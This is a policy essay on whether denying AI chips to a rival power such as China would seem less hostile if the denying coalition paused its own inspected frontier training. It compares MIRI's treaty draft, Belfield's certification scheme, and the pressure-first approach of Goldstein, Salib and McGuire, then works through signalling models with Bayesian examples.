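# Would a rival power see chip denial as less hostile if the denying states paused their own AI training?

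## The two policies and the argument that they differ

Chip denial means refusing a state the advanced chips used to train AI, the machines that make them, or remote access to computers that contain them. The United States has applied this policy to China since October 2022, though it has changed course many times. Meanwhile, American companies continued frontier training, which is the training of AI models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached.

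Under the second policy, the states that control the supply of chips could form a coalition that denies chips to an outsider (in practice most often China), halts its own frontier training for a period, and lets inspectors confirm the halt. The outsider would receive as few chips as under denial alone. One might still expect it to resent this policy less, because a coalition that stops its own laboratories looks more like it fears the technology than like it is trying to win with it.

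Whether that expectation is right depends on what the excluded power would believe. It would see a policy as hostile if it believed the policy aimed to weaken or subordinate it. No coalition has paused its own AI training while denying chips to a rival, so there is no reaction on record. The case for a less hostile reading therefore rests on an argument, and each of its steps needs to be examined separately.

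### What the chips do and who supplies them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many simple calculations in parallel. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. This work is usually measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The H200, a recent chip from the American company Nvidia, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and 25,000 chips would need about four months, provided that they can pass intermediate results to one another quickly. When the United States restricted two of Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, the company made versions for China with a slower link between chips, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research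 Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

Chips also run finished models, for example to answer a question or steer a machine. This is called inference, and a country that wants AI throughout its economy needs a great deal of it.

Few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia dominates the design of GPUs, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures its H200 chip, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the suppliers of chipmaking machines as ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States. American law also applies to foreign factories that use American technology, software or equipment, so Washington can often forbid a sale that involves no American company.

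China makes its own AI chips, mainly through Huawei, but not enough of them. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, puts Huawei's output of its newest AI chips for the year at 750,000, which together provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times China's total AI computing power. This estimate is rough. For Huawei's 2025 production alone, they cite figures of 200,000 and 800,000 chips.

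The present controls began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, phased in restrictions on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It extended the restrictions in 2023 to the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China, and in 2024 to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. The second Trump administration first required a licence for the H20, another weakened chip for the Chinese market, then approved its sale in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a 25 percent payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the government collects this payment as an import tariff when the chips pass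 through the United States for testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capping shipments of each product to China at half its American volume. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports, and in mid-July Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) still described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, AsiaOne reports. In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping them, and Washington issued a rule on remote access the same month.

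### Four policies

American chip denial has therefore had gaps, some of them deliberate. The question about hostility is easier to examine using four simpler, separate cases.

| Policy | Members' own frontier training | Inspection of members | Position of the excluded power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial alone | Continues | None | Outside, without chips |
| Denial with a slowdown | Continues at a slower pace | Possible, but not part of the definition | Outside, without chips |
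| Denial with an inspected coalition pause | Stops for a period | Inspectors confirm the halt | Outside, without chips |
| Denial with an inspected coalition pause and an open offer of membership | Stops for a period | Inspectors confirm the halt in every member state | Outside, but free to join on the members' terms |

The main comparison is between denial alone and denial with an inspected coalition pause. The other two policies are easy to confuse with the pause. In a slowdown, which its American advocates in 2026 call pacing, the members keep advancing their AI, and an outsider will struggle to distinguish deliberate slowness from ordinary delay. A breach of a pause is easier to define, because a single large training run is enough. China's reaction to a proposed slowdown is therefore only indirect evidence of how it would react to a pause.

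The open offer changes who decides whether the excluded power stays outside. If a new member accepts the halt and the inspectors and then receives chips like everyone else, exclusion becomes at least partly the excluded power's own choice. If it must accept both and still goes without chips, the offer is worth much less. A proposal that doesn't specify whether new members receive chips leaves unclear which policy it recommends.

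### Harm, motive and status

An excluded power can object to the harm denial does, the motive it sees behind the policy, or the inferior status the policy gives it. These objections usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

The harm is the loss of computing power and whatever depends on it. Bresnick calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Part of the loss is military. Procurement documents show that China's armed forces want AI that can combine sensor data, identify targets and support commanders, and some of that work needs advanced chips. A large part is civilian. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a mid-2025 analysis, describes Beijing's plans to spread AI through manufacturing and logistics, which require inference on a huge scale. Smuggling and rented computers in third countries reduce the loss but do not eliminate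 it.

A policy change can reduce the harm to a rival and still have a hostile motive. Washington's decision in July 2025 to let H20 sales resume reduced the prospective harm to China. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, in a remark quoted by Rhodium Group, that the purpose was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". An official in Beijing could see a sale made for that reason as hostile.

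The declared motives for denying chips have varied. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, placed computing among three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade, and Phillips-Robins and Tan quote him as wanting to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service also records concern about Chinese military use. In 2025 Trump administration officials claimed that the H20 ban had been a bargaining chip all along. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the moves of January 2026, which reopened H200 sales while Congress considered closing off remote access, sent "mixed signals" about American aims. Observers in Beijing could find evidence in this record for military caution and a wish to stay ahead,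 and some for bargaining.

Status depends on rank, and a short-lived American rule of January 2025 ranked countries explicitly, sorting them into three tiers and putting China in the lowest with Russia and North Korea. The H200 rule is more generous with chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security says one purpose of its conditions is to keep the buyer's country from exceeding the United States in advanced computing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, would permit exports only while American computing power in AI data centres is at least ten times China's. Under such a ratio, China might receive many chips and still object to the rank it implies.

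A coalition pause does not reduce the direct harm of chip denial. A factory in Shenzhen that lacks chips for inference gets none when a laboratory in California stops a training run. If the pause makes denial seem less hostile, it must therefore do so by changing the motive the excluded power infers, that power's status, or how far it is behind the coalition.

Suppose, for illustration, that the members lead by 12 months and that denial has cut the excluded power to half the members' normal pace. After a year of denial alone, the lead grows to 18 months. If the members also slow to half pace, it stays at 12. If they pause and the excluded power carries on, it falls to 6. But if denial has almost stopped the excluded power's progress, or the coalition insists that it halt too, the pause preserves the 12-month lead, and Beijing could reasonably call that a freeze in the coalition's favour.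 Lead time in models is also only part of relative position, because the members could still design better chips and accumulate more of them while frontier training is halted.

Relative position matters most if the excluded power fears that its rival is close to a decisive advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of the controls from mid-2025, argues that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing artificial general intelligence with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. This is conjecture about a crisis that has not happened, but if it is right, a pause would ease that fear while the pause lasted, even if it did not improve Beijing's view of the coalition's intentions.

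### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a less hostile reading can be set out as follows.

1. **Hostility depends partly on inferred motive.** The excluded power reacts to what it thinks a policy is for, as well as to what the policy costs it. If only the cost counted, two policies with the same cost would provoke the same reaction.
2. **A pause is evidence of motive.** The idea is that of a costly signal, an act that reveals motive because a state with other motives would be unlikely to pay for it. A coalition bent on dominance would have little reason to idle its own laboratories. A pause is also a form of self-binding, the acceptance of a limit on one's own conduct that is costly to break. The premise is weaker if the pause is cheap, as it might be for a coalition with ten times the computing power, or if it is tactical restraint, adopted for advantage and dropped when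 the advantage ends.
3. **The excluded power can see that the pause is real.** Inspection that satisfies the members will not do by itself. The outsider has to believe the inspectors, and to believe that no member is training a model somewhere they have not looked.
4. **A common rule removes the charge of discrimination.** A discriminatory regime permits some states what it forbids to others. Under denial alone the members train frontier models and try to stop the excluded power from doing so. Under a pause nobody in the coalition trains them either. The rule on chips remains unequal all the same, since members keep theirs, and whether equality in training makes up for inequality in hardware is open to dispute.
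5. **Nothing else outweighs these effects.** The harm continues and may grow with every month of denial. Old grievances count as well. China has already answered the controls with restrictions on rare earths and other materials and with antitrust action against American chip companies, and a new signal would arrive in the middle of that quarrel.

The argument concludes only that the excluded power would see denial with a pause as less hostile than denial alone. It could still see both as hostile. The first two premises support an effect through motive and the fourth supports one through status, so either effect could hold if the other failed. Both effects depend on the third premise, because a pause that Beijing does not believe in would produce neither. A slowdown most weakens the second and third premises, while an open offer of membership mainly strengthens the fourth.

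The opposing view rejects the first premise. It belongs to the stricter forms of realism in international relations, which hold that states respond to one another's capabilities, whatever the motive. These realists argue that intentions are hard to observe and can change when a government does, so a prudent state prepares for what others are able to do to it. A coalition that pauses its own training keeps its full ability to deny chips, and it can start training again.

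Some accounts of Chinese behaviour fit this view. Bresnick argues that China knows Washington could cut off advanced chips at any time, and that a temporary relaxation does not change this expectation. Rhodium Group describes a principle in Beijing of never letting the country's security depend on its chief adversary. China's restrictions on H200 imports after Washington had agreed to sell them also fit, though a government that only wanted to protect Huawei's home market might have done the same. Both descriptions come from American analysts and concern the easing of denial, which is a different concession from a pause.

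A pause can matter even on the rival view. If the members stop training and the excluded power narrows the gap, a state that watches only capabilities has grounds for relief. The two views disagree about a pause that leaves the gap unchanged. Someone who accepts the first premise can still expect the excluded power to see chip denial as less hostile, because the coalition has shown something about its purpose. On the capability view, the excluded power has nothing to respond to.

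## What existing proposals ask of members and outsiders

People who want to halt frontier training usually want China in the agreement, while those who want to deny China chips usually want American training to continue. A coalition that paused its own training and kept China out would be combining parts of plans written for different purposes, and those parts are hard to reconcile.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

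*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt and includes an unusually full draft of the treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods.

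The draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller runs. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. These limits are well below the compute used to train frontier models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 somewhere between 50 and 100 models had used more than the draft would allow.

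Members would also give up some research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that uses about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft therefore restricts research that would advance general AI, and the halt is intended to last for decades if necessary. A coalition pause that stops only frontier training, and only for a period, would require much less of members.

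Within 120 days, each member must also gather its AI chips into sites that it declares and opens to inspectors. The rule applies to any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the proposal exempts smaller clusters. Owners keep their chips and can keep running existing models.

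An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, governs the agreement and acts only by consensus. Either country can also veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring. A training run in the middle band needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a Chinese official could stop a mid-sized run in California.

Scher and colleagues give Beijing so much because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They concede that their agreement gives up the American lead, and they think neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. Other advocates of a halt also assume that China would be a member. PauseAI, a campaign group, asks for a treaty that China must also sign, according to its answers to common questions in Astral Codex Ten's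 *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on the computation in a training run that would apply to everyone worldwide. Governments would enforce it through export controls, chip registries, production quotas and restrictions built into the hardware.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement MIRI proposes to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the front that Chinese Nationalists and Communists formed against Japan while their civil war was unfinished. The common enemy would be superintelligence. The essay distinguishes the agreement from nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, because the agreement would forbid superpowers to build superintelligence too. The wartime comparison depends on having the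 main rival inside the alliance. If the coalition consisted of the United States and its friends, Beijing would readily conclude that it was aimed at China.

### What MIRI's terms would mean for an excluded China

Under the draft, members deny AI chips and the machines that make them to states that stay out. An essay by MIRI about these states adds import bans on their AI services and restrictions on the raw materials their AI industry needs. Members may not fund, teach or otherwise help forbidden research anywhere in the world. If any state, member or not, moves towards superintelligence, the response escalates from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling hardware, which the coalition could destroy in extreme cases.

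MIRI's terms for outsiders are harsher than those China faces under American export controls. An excluded China would be denied chips, and its data centres would be under threat from states that had decided among themselves which research was too dangerous. Beijing might still treat a pause as some evidence of the coalition's motives. But if the coalition adopted MIRI's measures towards outsiders along with the pause, the package could easily look more hostile to Beijing than denial alone. A pause would make chip denial look less hostile only if the means of enforcement stayed the same.

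The essay's precedents for dealing with holdouts are North Korea and Iran, which suggests its author expected outsiders like them. Much of the pressure on holdouts would come from China itself, since most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. The essay also predicts that outsiders will run short of chips as their old ones fail. That is plausible for a small country, but China can replace some of its failed chips with Huawei's, even though Huawei's output is far below American levels. MIRI claims that no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included "China, the U.S., and their close allies", so the claim would need a new argument if China were outside the coalition.

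Taiwan makes the problem worse. The coalition needs its cooperation because TSMC's factories there produce most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without signing the agreement, as it already does with international nuclear inspections. Beijing might tolerate this in an arrangement it helped to lead, but a coalition that included Taiwan in practice and left China out would give Beijing a grievance unrelated to who is training which model.

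### Chips for certified states

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would instead use access to chips to enforce a common standard of AI regulation. Governments would regulate large training runs through advance notice, risk assessments, audits of data centres and independent tests of the finished models. An International AI Agency, modelled on the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, would check whether each country's regulatory system met the standard. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country without the agency's certificate could not import advanced chips.

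Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies pool their frontier training in a joint public-private project, which would keep building larger models rather than pause. He thinks this would be more legitimate and less adversarial than leaving the work to technology companies or single national projects. He may be right when the comparison is with an American national project, but the difference is less obvious from Beijing's position, since China would be outside both. Belfield does leave room for agreements with adversaries, but they are the last of the project's five phases.

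His terms on chips, however, could be fairly good for China. He lists it among the countries where regulating frontier AI is already government policy, so it could conceivably be certified and gain the right to import chips. The agency would also have a duty to promote research and share benefits. China could end up with more chips for its factories and laboratories but with less standing, while an American-led group trained the most advanced systems. By contrast, a coalition pause that outsiders could not join would restrain the members and leave China short of chips.

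### Denial as a bargaining tool

The proposals considered so far mostly treat chip denial as a way to enforce rules. Others treat it mainly as leverage, and they differ on when to use it.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will reject any deal to slow AI that puts it permanently in second place. They still want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling", by which they evidently mean holding back China's AI development, with chip denial as the obvious means. They describe the mutual deal they want as trading throttling for pacing, which implies that the pressure would ease once China agreed. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model and many Americans called for tighter chip controls, Goldstein and Salib had argued that the rational American response was international collaboration. Their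 2026 proposal still seeks collaboration but adds the threat of throttling.

On that premise, China would refuse to join any pause that preserved the members' lead, even if inspectors confirmed that everyone had stopped. MIRI's draft partly avoids this by setting its training limit well below the frontier, so that no member could extend its lead with a new training run. But existing models would remain in use, and the best of them are American.

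Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, makes the case for applying pressure first in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. The Council on Foreign Relations, which takes no institutional position, published the article before the Beijing summit of May 2026. McGuire argues that China was about eight months behind the United States and believed it could catch up. As long as China believed that, he expects it would use talks on AI safety to get American technology and would not keep an agreement that limited its progress.

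McGuire's main evidence is the only official dialogue on the subject up to then, held in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about the chip controls. McGuire also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes the same attitude. Its author recalls mentioning the years of work behind American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

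McGuire proposes closing every gap in the export controls, which he thinks could increase the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that if China saw itself falling rapidly behind and feared what American AI could do to it, it would finally have a reason to negotiate, because even modest limits on American systems would be worth having. China would also be more likely to comply with an agreement, because it would expect the United States to detect and punish cheating.

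This puts American restraint at the end of the process, when China might obtain it after losing most of its leverage. By McGuire's reasoning, a pause at the outset would offer that restraint too early and shrink the gap that was supposed to bring China into negotiations. This is a serious objection to using a pause to make chip denial seem less hostile.

McGuire's evidence supports this claim only in part. A government that brings up chip controls at a safety meeting may be acting in bad faith, or it may be stating what it wants in return for cooperating. The Soviet example also weakens his case, because if officials in Beijing believe that bargaining from weakness ruined the Soviet Union, making China weaker seems unlikely to encourage them to bargain. His account of nuclear diplomacy doesn't show that pressure works either. He says that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of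 substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both sides, and then reached two agreements within nine months. In that account, shared fear led to the agreements, and a wider gap would not obviously create shared fear.

China can also respond to pressure in kind. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war as effective enough to make President Trump back down. It also discusses the American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, one of the gaps McGuire wanted to close. It interprets the rule as an attempt to tighten controls without antagonising China too much, which falls short of maximum pressure.

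It is also unclear when the pressure would have achieved its purpose. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured suggested that a larger lead is always better. This matters for the plan proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, because it would let American companies slow only as far as their lead allowed. It matters more for McGuire, because the negotiation he promises begins at a point he doesn't define, and Beijing can't tell pressure meant to produce a later deal from pressure with no deal in view.

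A pause may also shrink the American lead less than McGuire's reasoning suggests, by under a month for each month it lasts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind in late 2026, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not closely follow American ones. Chinese laboratories learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes obtain secrets, so they have less to learn from when American laboratories slow down. ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to slowdowns and delayed releases. In a full halt, the effect would come later, because Chinese developers could keep learning from the last American models until they matched them.

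Contrary to McGuire, the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, wanted the American and Chinese governments to raise a joint slowdown immediately. Writing before their AI talks of September 2026, it argued that this required mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. Important groups might not take the idea seriously until a government made it a priority. That is a reason to start talking, but it doesn't show what China would accept.

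### Would an open door do more than the pause?

Offering to restore a state's access to chips if it joins would reduce the direct harm of denial, which a pause by the denying states would not. It would also address the complaint that Chinese representatives have made. McGuire reports that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the export controls the greatest constraint on the country's AI, and that Chinese representatives asked for relief from those controls at the 2024 meeting. There is no comparable record of them asking American laboratories to stop.

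Access to chips would be a large reward for joining. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, above the estimates of 9 to 12 times quoted earlier. Chips would keep much of their value in a pause because members could still use them for inference.

Beijing has not always acted as though it wanted American chips. In 2025, before it restricted H200 imports, its internet regulator told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* records. Beijing also reportedly planned to exclude from subsidy programmes the chips that Washington approved that December, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). If Beijing did this because it is reluctant to depend on its chief adversary, it would also resist an offer that the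 coalition could withdraw at will.

MIRI's terms are better than that on chips but worse on chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues give sales of chips between members a presumption of approval, but each transfer of chipmaking machines requires consensus on the Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. A country that joined late could therefore buy chips but might still be unable to buy the machines to make its own, and Beijing seems to want independence most. The country's own chip factories would also be monitored, and production would stop wherever monitoring was not possible. MIRI says that a departing member must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and would remain open to coercion afterwards.

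A late entrant might also have less authority than a founder. The draft allows the Council to expand, but the Council decides by consensus, so the existing members would presumably have to agree to give China a seat. If they refused, China would be accepting inspection under rules that only other countries could change. MIRI offers outsiders supervised computing power, help with costs and an invitation to join. These may suit a small state, but the veto China would have held as a founder is probably worth more to it than any of them.

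Belfield makes the simplest offer, chips in return for certified regulation. Goldstein and Salib offer relief from throttling in return for a deal that does not leave China permanently behind. McGuire offers no chips. He wants to keep export controls out of any safety dialogue, and he rejects loosening them because China might catch up and then use its new strength against the United States.

Offering China membership with access to chips would probably do more than a pause to reduce the harm of chip denial, and therefore the hostility that harm causes. It is less clear that China would join if the members kept training. It would then have to open its data centres to foreign inspectors while an American-led group moved further ahead, which is close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. A pause makes the terms of membership more equal, and access to chips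 gives China a reason to accept them. The proposals in the table differ mainly in how much of a pause and how much chip access they provide.

| Proposal | What members give up | What outsiders lose | Who inspects | How an outsider joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research towards more advanced general AI | Chips and chipmaking machines, with sanctions or sabotage if they approach superintelligence | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | It accepts the same limits and can then buy chips, though not automatically the machines |
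| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a worldwide limit | Computing power for runs above the limit | Auditors of the chip supply and of computing records | The plan is global and aims to leave nobody outside |
| Belfield | Freedom from regulation, while an allied project goes on training | Imports of advanced chips | An International AI Agency | The agency certifies its regulation, and it can then import chips |
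| Goldstein and Salib | Some speed, as part of a mutual deal | Freedom from throttling, if China refuses the deal | Depends on the deal | It agrees to slow down together with the United States |
| McGuire | Nothing at first, and perhaps modest limits later | American chips, remote access and chipmaking technology | The United States, with its own superior AI | It negotiates once the gap has widened, with no promise of chips |

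## What a pause can reveal about motive

When a coalition denies chips to another power, that power's officials can only infer the motive from the coalition's conduct. Much of what a state does to stay safe looks the same as what it would do to get ahead of a rival.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of this problem. Many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and isolate colonies. Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. Between the wars, Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". That may have been true, but Jervis points out that the trouble lay in the consequences of British policy.

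He explains the logic with a hunting story from Rousseau. If every hunter stays at his post, they trap a stag and all eat well. A hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit has a reason to run off first, so hunters who all prefer the stag can still end up chasing rabbits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. A government that doesn't know what its rival wants can't tell which of these games it is in.

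Suspicion can also lead a state to overlook options. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It set out what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, and it recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither would build.

A coalition may withhold chips because it fears what a rival would do with advanced AI, but the rival still loses something it wants for its own defence. How the rival should respond depends on what kind of coalition it faces. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states, which the standard advice is to deter, from insecure ones, which a show of strength may frighten further. Glaser was advising Americans about China and Russia, but officials in Beijing have to make the same judgment about Washington.

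### Why denial alone reveals little

Suppose the coalition is one of two types. A safety-seeker fears what frontier AI could do in anybody's hands, including its own. A dominance-seeker wants lasting superiority over the excluded power. Both have good reason to deny chips, so the denial does little to distinguish them. Official statements don't help much either, since a dominance-seeker can talk about safety without giving anything up.

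Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise. Applied to a pause, it reads:

P(safety | pause) = P(pause | safety) × P(safety) ÷ [P(pause | safety) × P(safety) + P(pause | dominance) × P(dominance)]

P(safety) is the probability the excluded power assigns, before any pause, to the coalition being a safety-seeker. P(pause | safety) is the probability that a safety-seeker would pause. P(safety | pause) is the probability the excluded power should assign to the coalition being a safety-seeker after seeing it pause.

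Beijing learns nothing from denial alone if both types are equally likely to deny chips. If its prior belief is 20 percent and each type would deny chips with probability 0.95, the formula gives 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.76), which is again 20 percent.

Suppose Beijing starts with a 20 percent estimate that the denying states seek safety rather than dominance, and that a safety-seeker would pause with probability 0.8. If a dominance-seeker would pause with probability 0.6, perhaps because it expects to lose little by pausing, a pause raises Beijing's estimate to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.48), or 25 percent. If a dominance-seeker would pause with probability 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or 67 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured Beijing's beliefs in this form.

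| Belief before the pause | Chance that a safety-seeker pauses | Chance that a dominance-seeker pauses | Ratio of the two chances | Belief after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 30% |

The ratio in the fourth column determines how far a pause shifts the rival's odds that the coalition is a safety-seeker. A ratio of 8 turns a prior of 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, into odds of 2 to 1. It turns a prior of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, into odds of only 8 to 19. The ratio would have to exceed 19 to convince a rival who starts at 5 percent that the coalition is more likely than not a safety-seeker. If a safety-seeker would pause with probability 0.8, a dominance-seeker would have to pause less than about one time in 24 for the ratio to be that high.

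If a pause is a real option, declining it is also evidence of motive. By the formula, with the numbers in the second row, continued training should lower the probability Beijing gives to a safety motive from 20 to about 5 percent. So the denying states may be wrong to treat denial with continued training as a neutral starting point. The longer they refuse a pause that others have proposed, the more doubt about their motive a later pause has to overcome. This effect is small if even a coalition that wanted safety would usually be too afraid of its rival to stop.

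### What makes a pause too expensive to fake

How much a pause reveals about motive depends on what a safety-seeking coalition and a dominance-seeking one would each give up by pausing. Suppose that a coalition gains some benefit from being believed, such as less retaliation or an easier negotiation, and that both types value it equally. Each type will pause if the benefit outweighs what it gives up. A pause therefore distinguishes the two only when the benefit outweighs the safety-seeker's loss but not the dominance-seeker's. If it outweighs both losses, both types pause and Beijing learns nothing about motive. If it outweighs neither, neither type pauses.

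A pause does not reveal a state's motive just by being expensive, since states seeking safety and states seeking dominance both lose revenue when a laboratory postpones its next model. It could reveal motive because a state seeking safety is relieved to see a dangerous training run cancelled, while a state seeking dominance loses something it wanted. But that loss may be small if its rival is short of chips, which is the weakest point in the case for a pause.

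Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by incurring them at the outset, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by publicly making a commitment that voters and other domestic audiences will punish them for breaking.

A pause can signal motive in two ways. The coalition's members give up months of research that they can't recover, and the loss grows for as long as the pause lasts. A public promise to stay within a limit also constrains them, but perhaps only weakly in this case. Beijing would have to believe that Americans would punish a president who restarted training, and many of them might well approve if the president said that China was catching up. An outsider would probably find the promise more convincing if breaking it would drive allies out of the coalition, or require expelling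 inspectors, which everyone would notice, than if only domestic opinion enforced it.

### Starting small

In a 2000 article and a 2005 book, Andrew Kydd built a formal model of how distrustful states might reassure each other. Yoder and Haynes explain and test the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). Two players interact twice, each time choosing simultaneously whether to cooperate. A benign player likes mutual cooperation best, whereas a hostile one would rather exploit a partner who cooperates. Each player knows its own type but can only assign a probability to the other's. The payoffs in the first round are a scaled version of those in the second.

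When the first-round stakes are very low, both types of player cooperate, the hostile ones hoping to exploit their partners for more later. When the stakes are very high and trust is low, even benign players don't dare to cooperate. At stakes between these, benign players cooperate and hostile ones take the immediate gain, so cooperating shows that a player is benign. Kydd proved that this middle range always exists, however little the players trust each other at first, though less trust requires lower first-round stakes. The range exists because both types lose the same amount if a partner exploits them, but only a hostile player gives up a gain by cooperating, so the benign player is always more willing to take the risk.

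For a coalition, this suggests a short inspected pause followed by longer ones. But a short pause is also the kind that a coalition seeking dominance could make with the least sacrifice. In the model, some step of the right size always exists, but governments may not be able to take it. Both players in the model also face the same single choice at the same time. A coalition that paused training while denying chips would be cooperating on training but not on hardware, and the excluded power would have to interpret the two together.

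Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting a partner, while a hostile player earned 67 cents for mutual cooperation and $1 for exploiting a partner. Mutual defection paid 33 cents, and a player whose partner exploited them got nothing. The computer told players that the chance of a benign partner was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between one-fifth and twice as much as the second. After the first round, the players guessed their partner's type for another 50 cents and said how sure they were.

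The signals worked as Kydd predicted, but much less well. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If about half of all players were benign, as the random assignment implies, they cooperated less than 1.5 times as often as hostile players at the lowest stakes and five to six times as often at the highest. Even the higher ratio is below the 8 in the favourable rows of the table, and many benign players wouldn't take the risk at the highest stakes.

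Low trust reduced cooperation more than the theory predicts. When players began with a one-third chance of a benign partner, pairs who were both benign failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. That chance is higher than the 20 percent assumed for Beijing above. Yoder and Haynes had also chosen conditions to favour cooperation. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for a government, but it is hard to see why a government with more to lose would be easier to reassure.

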